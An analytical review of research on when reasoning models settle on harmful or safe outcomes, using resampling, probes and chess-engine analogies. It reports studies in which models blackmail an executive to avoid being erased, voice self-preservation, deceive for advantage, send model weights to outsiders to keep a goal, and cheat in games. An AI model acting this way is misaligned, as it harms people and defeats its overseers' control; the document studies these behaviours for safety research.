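To measure how much the thinking leaves open, Ri and colleagues sampled eight thinking traces per prompt and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. The model then wrote eight final responses from each cut. If q is the share of the eight that refuse, the continuation variance is the average of

4q(1 − q).

This score is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, multiplied by 4 so that its maximum is 1. Eight tosses of a fair coin would score 0.875 on average, not 1, because they often don't split evenly. All four models scored below 0.2 after 20% of the thinking, and their scores fell further at later cuts. Ri and colleagues conclude that the thinking mostly follows a course set early on.

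However, the model wrote these responses immediately after the cut, without finishing its thinking. If it always refused when stopped at 20% but always complied after thinking in full, the continuation variance would be zero at both points. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in algorithmic tasks. Models could often answer correctly straight from the prompt, but they often answered incorrectly when stopped partway through their reasoning, and their answers became reliably correct only near the end. In the safety study, most models also complied more often after more thinking, although forcing them to think past their natural stopping point changed little.

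Ri and colleagues also compared 32 responses per prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off. The majority label changed for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the set. No model improved on both sets, since three became more compliant overall and GPT-OSS-20B refused more. These figures are a poor measure of how much chance affects the outcome. If a model always refuses a prompt without thinking and always answers it with thinking, the label changes even though the outcome is settled in both modes. The label also stays the same when a prompt's refusal rate falls from 0.95 to 0.55, although the model is then almost as likely to answer as to refuse.

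Some thinking traces seem to switch between refusing a request and complying with it. To test whether these switches matter, Ri and colleagues took four traces for each of 500 prompts and had three language models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once. The researchers then sampled 100 final responses from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. In about 74% of cases, at least 95% of the responses sampled before the switch already ended the same way. Between 71% and 92% of switches had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports a similar result for mathematics and science questions, where sentences opening with words such as "wait" were about as common after the model had settled on its answer as before.

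The remaining switches did have an effect, and 87% to 98% of them moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested. These are candidates for real turning points. There was roughly one for every 5 to 11 traces, which is not especially rare for a set that includes many prompts with a nearly fixed outcome.

### A hundred prompts

A probe that separates refused prompts from answered ones shows that the prompts differ, but not that each prompt has a fixed outcome, because the probe's training data contained only one response per prompt.

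Suppose a test has 100 prompts. The model refuses 40 of them with probability 0.02, another 40 with probability 0.98, and the last 20 with probability 0.50. Half of all responses are refusals, so the total variance is 0.25.

| Source of variance | Calculation | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between prompts | 0.8 × 0.48² | 0.184 | 74% |
| Chance within the 80 lopsided prompts | 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.98 | 0.016 | 6% |
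| Chance within the 20 borderline prompts | 0.2 × 0.50 × 0.50 | 0.050 | 20% |

The prompts account for 74% of the variance and the random token draws for 26%. About three quarters of that 26% comes from the 20 borderline prompts.

A probe that gave each prompt's exact refusal probability, but had no information about the random draws that follow, would have an AUROC of 0.96 and a balanced accuracy of 88%. The best scores in the study are about that high, so they are compatible with a fifth of the prompts being about as likely to be refused as answered. The continuation variance would not clearly reveal those prompts either. If the model responded to the whole set without any thinking, the average variance over groups of eight responses would be 0.23, only slightly above the limit of 0.2 that all four models stayed under.

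Pivotal tokens could account for the most variation in outcomes on borderline prompts, where two runs of the same prompt often end differently. They can also occur on other prompts, but only in a small share of responses.

If all 100 prompts are harmful, the model gives 50 unsafe responses on average. About 39 come from the prompts it nearly always answers, 10 from the borderline prompts and fewer than one from those it nearly always refuses. Most of the unsafe output in this example does not depend on an unlucky draw. For a better-trained model that nearly always refuses harmful requests, borderline prompts and rare draws could produce most of the failures.

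### How many prompts are borderline

Larsen's repeated runs give a rough idea of the real mixture. Depending on the model, 6.7% to 12% of the harmful prompts had fewer than 16 of their 20 marks in agreement. For Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 1, a single response matched the verdict from many samples 90.3% of the time. In the example above, it would match 88% of the time.

The true share of coin tosses is probably lower than in the example, because Larsen used three labels rather than two and some of the disagreement came from the judge. The requests were also plain, so the share could differ for the jailbreaks that Ri and colleagues used.

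Simple features of a prompt, such as its length and the number of sensitive words, predicted with an AUROC of 0.73 which prompts would be unstable. Prompts with obviously harmful words tended to be more stable, while prompts with several sentences tended to be less stable. The prompt therefore affects how stable the outcome is as well as which outcome is more likely.

### The first fifth of the thinking

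Ri and colleagues first cut the thinking trace at 20%, which is 400 tokens into a trace of 2,000. The low variance at that point fits an outcome fixed by the prompt, by one pivotal token in the first sentence, or by many small steps spread over the 400 tokens. Sentence-by-sentence resampling of R1-8B showed that the outcome can be settled before the first cut, since the first sentence settled it for many of the selected prompts.

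In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) found that the safety of a response became predictable more gradually. They trained probes on reasoning models that had received no further safety training after learning to reason. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the probe's F1 score, which combines the share of safe responses it finds with the share of its safe predictions that are correct, rose steadily from about 50 before the thinking to between 75 and 80 at its end. Reliable prediction required about half of the thinking. Some of the rise might have occurred even if the outcome was already settled, since a response may be easier to predict when the model is about to write it. Still, the steady rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that little changes after the prompt.

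Stronger evidence comes from situations where both outcomes are known to be possible. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) put four reasoning models in five simulated settings, such as a card game and a used-car sale, where deception gives the model an advantage but nobody asks for it. They kept only situations that produced both honest and deceptive runs. They then sampled 50 continuations from selected points in each trace, letting the model continue reasoning each time.

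Depending on the model, 16% to 58% of the deceptive traces contained a sentence that raised the chance of deception by more than 0.3. On average, the first such sentence came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models in the safety study, was at the lower end of both ranges. Deception is a different behavior from compliance with a harmful request, and the selection leaves out every situation that always ends the same way. But when the prompt leaves the outcome open, the turning point can evidently come long after the first fifth of the reasoning.

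### Early answers in other tasks and larger models

The safety study used models of moderate size, while Boppana and colleagues tested much larger ones, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B, on multiple-choice questions. On general knowledge questions, their probes predicted the model's final answer well from the start. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from the first step to the last. On graduate-level science questions, the predictions started near chance and improved gradually.

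In larger DeepSeek models, the final answer to the general knowledge questions was easier to predict early. If judging a request is like recalling a fact, larger models may settle more requests at the prompt. Requests that take reasoning to assess could be settled later, as the science questions were. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) also found later settling on reasoning benchmarks. Most of its five models got 40% to 60% of the way through their reasoning before they had first reached their final answer on half of the questions.

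Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found the same dependence on difficulty in five smaller models. Before the models began reasoning, probes predicted answers to yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, social behavior and sport with AUROCs of 0.81 to 1.00. AUROCs were 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, the task where reasoning improved accuracy most.

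*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before the thinking began, probes could predict with AUROCs above 0.90 whether a model would call a software tool. The prediction at that point matched the one at the end of the thinking just over 80% of the time, so the decision may have changed in almost a fifth of cases.

Both studies also pushed the model's internal state in the direction the probe had found, and this often reversed the answer or the decision. This is evidence that the direction affects the outcome, but weaker evidence that the model had decided before it started to reason, because both studies kept pushing at every token while the model wrote.

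A probe can also pick up something other than the decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested Qwen3.5-4B on logic puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 97% of the time, while another identified the eventual answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. A probe can therefore score well by detecting the word the model is about to write. But for Qwen3-8B on general knowledge questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. The problem is also less serious for a probe at the first thinking token, since the final response is usually far off.

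A probe that seems to predict refusal may also just be detecting that the model has recognized danger. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) used a method that describes a medical model's internal states in words. While the model read 14 unsafe requests that it went on to refuse, safety concerns appeared in 11 cases but refusal language in only 5. By the time it answered, refusal language appeared in all 14. The same concerns had also appeared for six requests that it complied with. This tiny sample suggests that a model can recognize danger without having decided to refuse. But recognizing danger can't alone explain the high scores in the safety study, because Qwen3-8B complied with most harmful and most harmless requests. A probe that could only tell the two kinds apart would have predicted its refusals poorly.

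### Long agent tasks

A model's response to a single request depends only on the prompt and the tokens the model samples. An agent, a model that works through many steps with tools such as web search, also receives new text as it works. Its state at the first token cannot reflect search results it has not yet received, so the prompt should determine less of the outcome than it does for a single response.

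*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict failure on research tasks from agents' stated confidence and token probabilities, using five models of 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. No signal had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a task, but stated confidence reached 0.85 at the end. One likely reason is that agents often abandon a line of search. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web browsing, 87% of runs included at least one change of direction, with an average of 8.5 per run. These were failures to find an answer rather than harmful acts, and a probe of the models' internal state might have predicted them earlier.

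The outcome of a long task can also be uncertain even when each decision looks settled. Suppose an agent has 50 chances to do something harmful and declines each with probability 0.99, so that a probe at any one of them would show a nearly certain refusal. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful act is still almost 40%, and the variance of the overall outcome (harm or no harm) is 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25.

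## The case that influence builds up across the reasoning

A reasoning model may write hundreds of sentences before it acts. If influence builds up gradually, each sentence makes a harmful act only slightly more or less likely. The closest tests of this idea use scenarios in which a model reasons and then acts, such as by sending an email or calling a tool.

### Blackmail in a simulated office

Macar and colleagues used a blackmail scenario in which an AI assistant named Alex learns from company emails that an executive, Kyle, will erase it in seven minutes and is having an affair. They studied 80 traces that ended in blackmail, drawn from four reasoning models (two Qwen models, DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron Ultra), and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Another model sorted the sentences into six types: assessing the situation, stressing how little time was left, identifying leverage over Kyle, making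 a plan, writing out the email, and declaring that Alex must survive.

The first measure was counterfactual importance, which compares how rollouts end with a given sentence and with a different one in its place. On average, it was fairly uniform across the six sentence types. Gradual influence would produce this result, but so would a single decisive sentence per trace if its type varied between traces, such as an assessment in some and a plan in others.

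The researchers then counted only rollouts in which the removed idea never came back. Planning sentences now stood out, such as one proposing to tell Kyle by email that his affair would come to light. Self-preservation sentences, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. They also stopped reappearing sooner than any other type, after one to four rounds of removal.

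If half of all rollouts end in blackmail, a score in that range means a change of two to four percentage points. Chance alone would make two sets of 100 rollouts with the same true rate differ by about 0.01 on this measure. Unless the researchers pooled rollouts before comparing them, the lower scores suggest that the outcome hardly varied at many of these points. No type of sentence can have much effect where nearly every rollout ends in blackmail.

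### Why removing a sentence can hide its effect

Let a be the chance of blackmail when a plan to threaten Kyle appears somewhere in the reasoning, and b the chance when it never appears. Suppose that after the experimenter removes the sentence containing the plan, the model writes the plan again later with probability r. The chance of blackmail then falls from a to ra + (1 − r)b, a drop of

(1 − r)(a − b).

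Suppose the chance of blackmail is a = 0.9 with the plan and b = 0.1 without it, and the plan returns with probability r = 0.9 after the sentence stating it is removed. Removing the sentence then lowers the chance of blackmail by only 0.08, although the plan itself raises it by 0.80. The importance score is 0.03 if the plan can return and 1.76 if it cannot.

This is the formula behind the 1 − q bound, applied to an idea instead of a token. The high score shows that blackmail depends on the plan, but the prompt or the earlier reasoning had already made the plan very likely.

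Part of the high score also follows from how the measure selects rollouts. A rollout that never mentions threatening Kyle can hardly end in blackmail, but the omission may not be the cause. The model may have chosen a polite appeal for some unrelated reason and left out the threat as a result. The low score for self-preservation is less open to this objection, because a model can blackmail someone without writing about its own survival.

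Removing a sentence can fail to reveal its effect even when the idea does not return. If either of two sentences is enough to produce a threat, removing just one changes nothing. Bogdan and colleagues say their sentence-level analysis does not fully handle this problem, known as overdetermination.

### Sentences that predict an act without causing it

Reasoning about survival is associated with self-preserving behavior. *SurvAIval* (2026) tested AI agents that use tools over several turns, and compared three models' saved reasoning with ratings from a judge that could not see that reasoning. When an agent weighed its survival and did not reject it as a reason, the judge found self-preservation in 59% to 73% of episodes, depending on the model, compared with 14% to 20% when the agent concluded that survival should not count.

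These results are compatible with the blackmail experiment, since the situation could produce both the statement and the act. The emails announcing the shutdown stayed in the prompt throughout that experiment, so removing sentences about survival did not remove the threat to Alex. Macar and colleagues also accept that a model might have a motive that never appears in its written reasoning. In their separate study of résumé screening, they found that the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had very little effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

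In the résumé study, most kinds of sentence had small average effects. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate, and answered "yes" an average of 46% of the time across the eight prompts studied. For one résumé, noting that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a "yes" by 7.5 percentage points. For another, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. Most of the other listed effects were below four points.

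These averages are probably too small to explain the decisions, although they look like gradual influence. A 46% chance has a variance of about 0.25, and a sentence that changes the chance by 0.03 reduces that variance by 0.0009 (0.03 squared) on average, so reaching a decision would take about 275 such sentences. Unless the reasoning was that long, some sentences must have had much larger effects in individual traces. Those effects would partly cancel in the average if the same kind of sentence helped a candidate in one trace and hurt one in another.

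### Moving the reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Macar and colleagues' experiment with hints gives better evidence for gradual influence, because it follows individual traces. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to a version of Qwen-14B that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They ran each question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They kept 40 questions where the hint made the model at least ten percentage points more likely to choose the hinted answer. For each one, they picked a trace that gave this answer without mentioning the hint.

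They then cut the trace after its first sentence, placed that sentence under the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer increased as more of the trace was included, usually gradually and without a large jump at any one sentence.

The hint affected the reasoning partly by making the model reconsider less. The token "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the hint was present, and a change like this can add up. Suppose a model has 20 occasions to write "Wait" and does so with probability 0.10 each time. It has a 12% chance of never reconsidering. Lowering the probability to 0.07 raises that chance to 23%, although no single missing "Wait" would look important.

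All 40 traces ended in the hinted answer, so every curve had to rise. The evidence for gradual influence is how many sentences the rise took. Working with whole sentences is less of a drawback here than in a search for pivotal tokens, because a sentence with no jump is unlikely to contain a token with a large effect, unless another token in the same sentence cancelled that effect.

However, the curves do not show when the outcome was settled in the original runs. The model wrote the reasoning with the hint in its prompt, so the reasoning is forced text when it follows the plain question, and the averaging identity does not apply. With the hint present, the model may have been likely to choose the hinted answer from the start, and the original outcome curve would then have been high and nearly flat. The experiment shows that the hint's influence was spread through the text, but the prompt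 may still have largely settled the answer.

The chance of a correct answer can also change both slowly and suddenly within one trace. Bogdan and colleagues studied a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first worked toward the wrong answer, 20, and its chance of success declined steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. In the thirteenth, it proposed converting the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. It then reached the correct answer, 19.

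### One letter before a harmful act

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) found a situation in which one token almost completely determined the action that followed. They paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts. In each, a model could keep its goal only by doing the harm. In one, the goal was to avoid being offline for ten minutes, and the harm was sending a company's model weights to an unauthorized outsider.

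The model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, first answered with a single letter that stood for either harm or refusal. In a second message, the experimenters asked it to act by making one tool call and told it that it could reconsider. To test the letter's effect, they inserted each letter once in ten versions of every conflict. The model took the harmful action in 2,483 of 2,520 cases (98.5%) after the harmful letter and in 71 of 2,520 (2.8%) after the refusal letter.

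When the model chose the letter itself, the prompt had settled the choice in most conflicts before the letter was drawn. In 135 conflicts the chance of choosing harm was near 1, and in 62 it was near 0, which leaves 55 where it was more open. The researchers also had the model compare goals by importance and harms by severity. Added together, the two resulting ratings explained about 56% of the variation in its preference for harm on held-out conflicts.

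The design gives the letter unusual influence over the act that follows, because the model does no reasoning beforehand, has to state its choice in one token, and then picks between an act that matches the choice and one that contradicts it. The letter predicted the model's behavior much less well in less constrained formats. When the experimenters added a fictional office setting to the conflict over model weights, the probability of the harmful letter was below 0.001 in all ten versions. But all ten responses were harmful when the model described its next step in words instead, and all ten were harmful when it made a tool call.

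Across 94 conflicts in a simulated mailbox, 45.3% of runs ended in harm when the prompt displayed the emails and named the harmful action as the only way to keep the goal. The rate was 25.4% when the model had to work out the action from the emails, and 2.8% when it also had to find and open the emails. In that last version, 84% of runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal, so an agent may avoid harm because it never reaches the choice.

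### How gradual influence and a single draw fit together

A token can determine the act that follows even if earlier text has determined which token the model will write. In Jaipersaud and Creager's fitted model, if w is the probability of the harmful letter, the probability of a harmful act is

0.034 + 0.947w.

The variance that the draw resolves, w(1 − w) × 0.947², changes with w, even though the gap between the two letters stays at 0.947.

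| Probability of the harmful letter | Probability of a harmful act | Share of remaining variance resolved by the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 90% |
| 0.84 | 0.83 | 85% |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 32% |

The middle row shows the original, short version of the conflict over model weights. The model chose the harmful letter in 24 of 30 runs, and its action matched its chosen letter every time.

Now suppose a model reasons for forty sentences before it writes the letter. The reasoning moves w in small steps from 0.50 to either 0.99 or 0.01, with equal probability. By the same arithmetic, the reasoning resolves about 86% of the initial variance, the letter less than 4%, and the tool call the remaining 10%. Forcing the opposite letter would still change the chance of a harmful act by 0.95.

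The 98% and 3% figures are therefore compatible with gradual influence. The hint experiment does not show how uncertain the final answer letter was. The letter could have been nearly certain by the time the model reached it, or the reasoning could have left the answer partly open until chance decided it at that letter.

### Token, sentence, plan or tool call

Influence in the same trace can look gradual or abrupt depending on the size of the unit analyzed. In slides for a 2026 machine learning conference, Macar and colleagues still list the right unit as an open question. Bogdan and colleagues prefer sentences because they are more coherent than tokens and often match a step in the reasoning, while a paragraph can mix several.

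A passage settles the same amount of the outcome whether it is measured by token or by sentence. On-policy, the expected squared change in the probability of an unsafe output over a sentence equals the sum of the expected squared changes over its tokens. A sentence can therefore resolve most of the variance in the outcome even if none of its tokens resolves much.

Suppose a model is equally likely to blackmail Kyle or to appeal to him politely, and both plans begin with the words "The best option is to email Kyle and". The chance of blackmail stays at 0.50 through these shared words. If the next four tokens gradually make a threat clear, it might rise to 0.62, 0.75, 0.88 and 1. The full sentence raises the chance by 0.50, but no single token raises it by the 0.2 that Abdin and colleagues used to illustrate a pivotal token. The choice between the two plans is abrupt, but it looks gradual when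 measured token by token.

Interchangeable wordings cause a different problem when they are possible at the same position. If the model writes "threaten" and an experimenter swaps in "warn", the plan may stay the same, so the token would seem not to matter. The outcome curve would still shift at that token, because the model might have written "thank" instead. If thirty wordings of a threat had a probability of 2% each, Forking Paths Analysis, with its 5% cut-off, would sample none of them, although the model would write one of them 60% of the time.

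For an agent, a natural unit is one action and its result. A tool call can have effects that later text cannot undo, such as sending an email, and it can return information that changes every later choice. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's first chosen action from its list of options and ran the agent again. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time, and the two runs were mostly on different pages. After that, comparing the runs step by step means little, but one can still compare their success rates.

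### Restarting an agent from each step

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) drew outcome curves for agents that fix software bugs. Their main agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B and had up to 100 steps per task. To restart it partway through a failed run, they rebuilt the software environment, repeated the recorded commands and checked that the results matched. The agent then continued with fresh random draws, and the project's tests determined whether it succeeded.

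The researchers used eight continuations at widely spaced steps, searched between neighboring points where the success rate differed by at least 0.25, and then confirmed the largest drop with up to 32 continuations. Each curve took 331 continuations on average, including some that tested where other models had placed the mistake.

On 105 of the 150 tasks, the agent got the same result in all eight initial runs, succeeding every time on 77 and failing every time on 28, much as the prompt view would predict. The curves come from 47 failed runs on 21 tasks where the agent had succeeded two to six times out of eight. The researchers called a failure a cliff if one drop made up at least half of the total loss, and erosion otherwise. They found 17 cliffs and 30 cases of erosion. A weaker agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, had 20 cliffs and 40 cases of erosion.

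This is the most direct evidence that failures often build up over several steps, though the "erosion" in many of these failures seems to involve a few substantial losses rather than an even decline. In the median run, the largest drop made up 39% of the loss, whereas an even decline over 61 steps, the average length of a run, would put less than 2% in each. The largest drop sometimes spans several steps, because the researchers did not test every one.

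Some of the decline also came from the agent running out of steps. When the researchers restored the full 100 steps on ten runs, eight kept the same classification. To reduce the effect of noise, they fitted curves that could only fall, which also hides any recoveries.

The largest drop in the chance of success usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. In one run, a file search at the sixth step turned the agent towards the wrong part of the program, and successes fell from 9 in 32 continuations to none in 32. Four language models read the failed runs, but only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. At about two thirds of the steps they chose, the chance of success did not fall. However, the location of the largest drop is itself uncertain, since the researchers'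 procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time in simulations based on the measured curves.

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) also found signs of early commitment. They ran Llama-3.1-70B repeatedly on questions that require several searches. When the model's internal states at the fourth step were more similar across runs, the runs varied less overall. The correlation was only −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation, so later steps could still have had a large effect.

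Other researchers ask where a correction would help. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run at a time and reruns the rest to find replacements that turn failure into success. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tested corrections on a larger scale. They took 1,864 runs and, at every step except the last, inserted one of four kinds of help, such as a critic's feedback or an action from a stronger model. They then let the agent finish, which produced about 82,000 continuations.

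The best step to intervene tended to differ between the four kinds of help, with correlations of only 0.02 to 0.19 within a run. This suggests that a failed run may not have a single step that is best for every kind of correction. But the total works out to about 11 continuations per run for each kind of help, probably one per step, so chance would have lowered the correlations. Measures of the model's uncertainty were moderately good at identifying runs that would fail, with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but poor at ranking the steps where help would work.

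These agents failed at ordinary tasks, and harmful behavior may develop differently. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) studied cheating in runs of ten Wordle games, where the agent remembered earlier games and could find the hidden solution. Among the three models that cheated, the first cheat often came after several games, and the model then almost always cheated again. The first cheat may have been a pivotal step, or the wins and losses before it may have gradually made cheating more likely. Restarting the runs before and after each game would distinguish between these explanations.

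## How chess and Go engines find blunders and critical moments

Chess and Go players also make a series of choices they cannot take back, and software called engines can mark the moves where a game went wrong. Engines play far better than any human, and researchers have used them to grade millions of moves. An engine's score assumes near-best play from both sides, while an outcome curve reflects what one model would usually write, so an engine can detect a kind of mistake that ordinary resampling misses.

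### How an engine scores a position

A chess engine searches through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best option. Scores are traditionally measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value. A score of +300 means White has an advantage worth about three pawns, and −300 means Black does.

Search depth is how far ahead the engine looks, counted in plies (a ply is one move by one player). A deeper search takes longer but is more likely to find a strong reply several moves away. Acher and Esnault (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines*, ran the engine Stockfish at depth 20 on 270 million positions from nearly 5 million games. Each position took about six seconds, so the full analysis would have taken around 50 years on a single machine. That is under six minutes per game,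 whereas Ko and colleagues' outcome curves took an average of two and a half hours of GPU time per solution.

To grade a move, a chess or Go engine subtracts the move's score from the best move's score. The difference is the player's loss, and a large enough loss is a blunder.

### From pawns to winning chances

Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, identifies the main weakness of measuring losses in pawns, which is that the same loss matters much less in a winning position than in an equal one. The chess website Lichess therefore converts a score of c centipawns into a chance of winning:

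Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c)) − 1).

The curve is based on games between players rated about 2300, which is strong amateur level. On this curve, two losses of 300 centipawns look very different.

| Score before and after the move | Chance before | Chance after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to −300 | 50.0% | 24.9% | 25.1 points |
| +900 to +600 | 96.5% | 90.1% | 6.4 points |

A second formula turns each loss into an accuracy score, about 31% for the first move and 75% for the second.

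Sources differ on how likely a player is to win with a given engine score. A user in the Lichess forum thread *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* points out that Stockfish's documentation equates a one-pawn advantage with a 50% chance of winning and almost no chance of losing. If a draw counts as half a win, that is about 75%, while the Lichess formula gives 59% for the same advantage. The two sources may describe different players or define a centipawn differently.

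*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) labels a move a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. On the Lichess curve, which converts engine evaluations to winning chances, a player in an equal position reaches that threshold by losing about 110 centipawns, while a player ahead by 900 centipawns must lose nearly 400.

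### Win rate and score lead in Go

A Go game ends with a margin in points, so a Go engine can report both who is likely to win and by how much. The documentation for KataGo, a leading open-source engine, defines the win rate as a number from 0 to 1 and the score lead as the number of points the leading side would have to lose for the game to be even. KataGo also reports the average final score when it plays against itself, but the documentation recommends using the score lead instead, because KataGo doesn't always try to win by as much as possible.

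An average margin can favor the player who is more likely to lose. In *Score mean versus probability*, a Go player, xela, describes a position where capturing a large group would win the game by 50 points and failing would lose it by 2. If the capture works 10% of the time, the player wins by an average of 3.2 points but loses nine games in ten. KataGo's developer proposed the even-game definition in another forum thread, *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, after a user complained that the average was misleading.

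Harm scores for text have the same problem. Suppose a judge scores responses from 0 to 1 and counts anything above 0.75 as unsafe. One prefix always leads to a response that scores 0.3. Another leads to a score of 1 in 30% of rollouts and 0 in the rest. Both average 0.3, but the unsafe probability is 0 for the first and 0.3 for the second.

Measuring errors in points can also make strong players look weak. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 games by professionals with 200 by tournament engines. It counted a move as an error if KataGo judged that the move lost more than three points. By this measure, the engines erred on 21.0% of moves and the professionals on 5.0%.

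The way engines play nearly decided games inflates their error rate. An engine that is winning often gives up a few points to make the position simpler and safer, and each such move counts as an error. An engine that is losing often plays on with hopeless attacks, whereas a professional would resign. When Cerioli and colleagues counted only moves made before either side's chance of winning first passed 90%, the error rates were 2.1% for the engines and 4.4% for the professionals. Timing may explain part of this gap, because the engines' games passed 90% earlier and the professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves.

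### Difficulty, skill and time

A blunder can reflect a weak player, a lack of time or a difficult position. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) compared these three factors in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*. They didn't rely on engine scores because an engine may rank one move above another when both lead to the same result, so choosing the lower-ranked move isn't clearly an error.

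They used tablebases instead, which solve every chess position with at most six pieces. Programmers build them by working backwards from positions where the game is over. A tablebase shows whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play, and a move is a blunder only if it makes that result worse for the player. The data covered 24.6 million positions from amateur online games and 880,000 from games between top players. They excluded positions that were already lost, because no move could make the result worse.

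Their simplest measure of difficulty is blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. Let β be that share, and suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The player then blunders with probability

β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best-fitting c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. If half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of 6% for amateurs and 1% for top players. If nine in ten are blunders, the rates rise to 38% and 8%.

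Anderson and colleagues then trained a classifier on 600,000 positions from amateur games to predict whether the player would blunder. Players had blundered in half of the positions.

| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% |
| Time left on the clock | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Difficulty of the position | 75% |
| All three | 75% |

Top players rated 2700 blundered more often when 90% of the possible moves were blunders than amateurs rated 1200 did when 30% were. Skill mattered more when players faced the same position. In 25 positions that had each produced over 500 blunders, a player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy. In a few positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

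McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tried to predict blunders in whole games, where no tablebase is available. Their neural network was right 67.7% of the time given only the board, and 71.7% given additional details such as the players' ratings, the clock and the engine's score. Guessing would again give 50%. A related task was to predict, for positions that had occurred more than ten times, whether over 10% of the players who reached each one had blundered. Accuracy rose to 76.9%, possibly because grouping many players averages out individual luck.

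Dangerous positions in chess and Go are partly recognizable before anyone moves. Similarly, a text prefix would be dangerous if many of the likely next tokens lead to failure, even if the model then samples a safe one.

### Do games turn on a few moves?

In a solved position, the result with best play can only be a win, a draw or a loss. This three-value scale means that the result can change only in jumps, so a player who loses from a drawn position must have blundered at least once. Anderson and colleagues describe a softer kind of mistake, where two moves both keep the draw but one sets the opponent harder problems. A player who always chose the move that set easier problems would gradually give up practical chances without changing the tablebase result.

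Barthelemy (2024), in *Fragility of Chess positions*, looks for critical moments using a network of which pieces attack and defend each other. A piece is central if many of the shortest paths through the network pass through it, and a position's fragility is the total centrality of the pieces under attack. In 20,685 games, mostly by famous players, fragility typically rose for about eight moves, peaked around the sixteenth move, and then faded over about fifteen moves.

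In 1,000 of these games, Stockfish's scores before the peak averaged about 30 centipawns in White's favor, with a spread of about 70. Large advantages for either side mostly came afterwards. Barthelemy concludes that the peak can be a turning point. However, the study reports no comparison with an arbitrary move. Chess games start out nearly equal and often end with a winner, so scores would spread out after almost any move in the middle of a game, just as outcome curves must end at 0 or 1. In five of nine celebrated games, the peak was within three plies of a move that commentators had singled out, but in the other four it was 8 to 28 plies away.

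The Go games give some evidence against the idea that a single blunder usually decides the game. In games between engines, a lead of 1.5 to 2 points in the opening was often enough to make the result nearly certain. An error is defined as a loss of three points, so a game could be decided without any errors. The professionals' games stayed undecided for longer because both players kept making mistakes that let the other catch up.

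Ismail adds up how much each player's moves lose over a whole game, on a scale where 1 is the difference between winning and losing. Magnus Carlsen lost an average of 0.41 per game in world championship matches, and Wilhelm Steinitz, the first official champion, lost 1.3. Carlsen's games lasted about 53 moves, so he lost less than 0.01 per move on average. But the same total could come from 53 small inaccuracies or from one serious mistake.

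A larger study gives better evidence that small losses matter. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) graded 5.8 million moves by professional Go players, taken from the first 60 moves of each game between 1950 and 2021. Each move's grade was KataGo's win rate after its own best move minus its win rate after the professional's move. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice.

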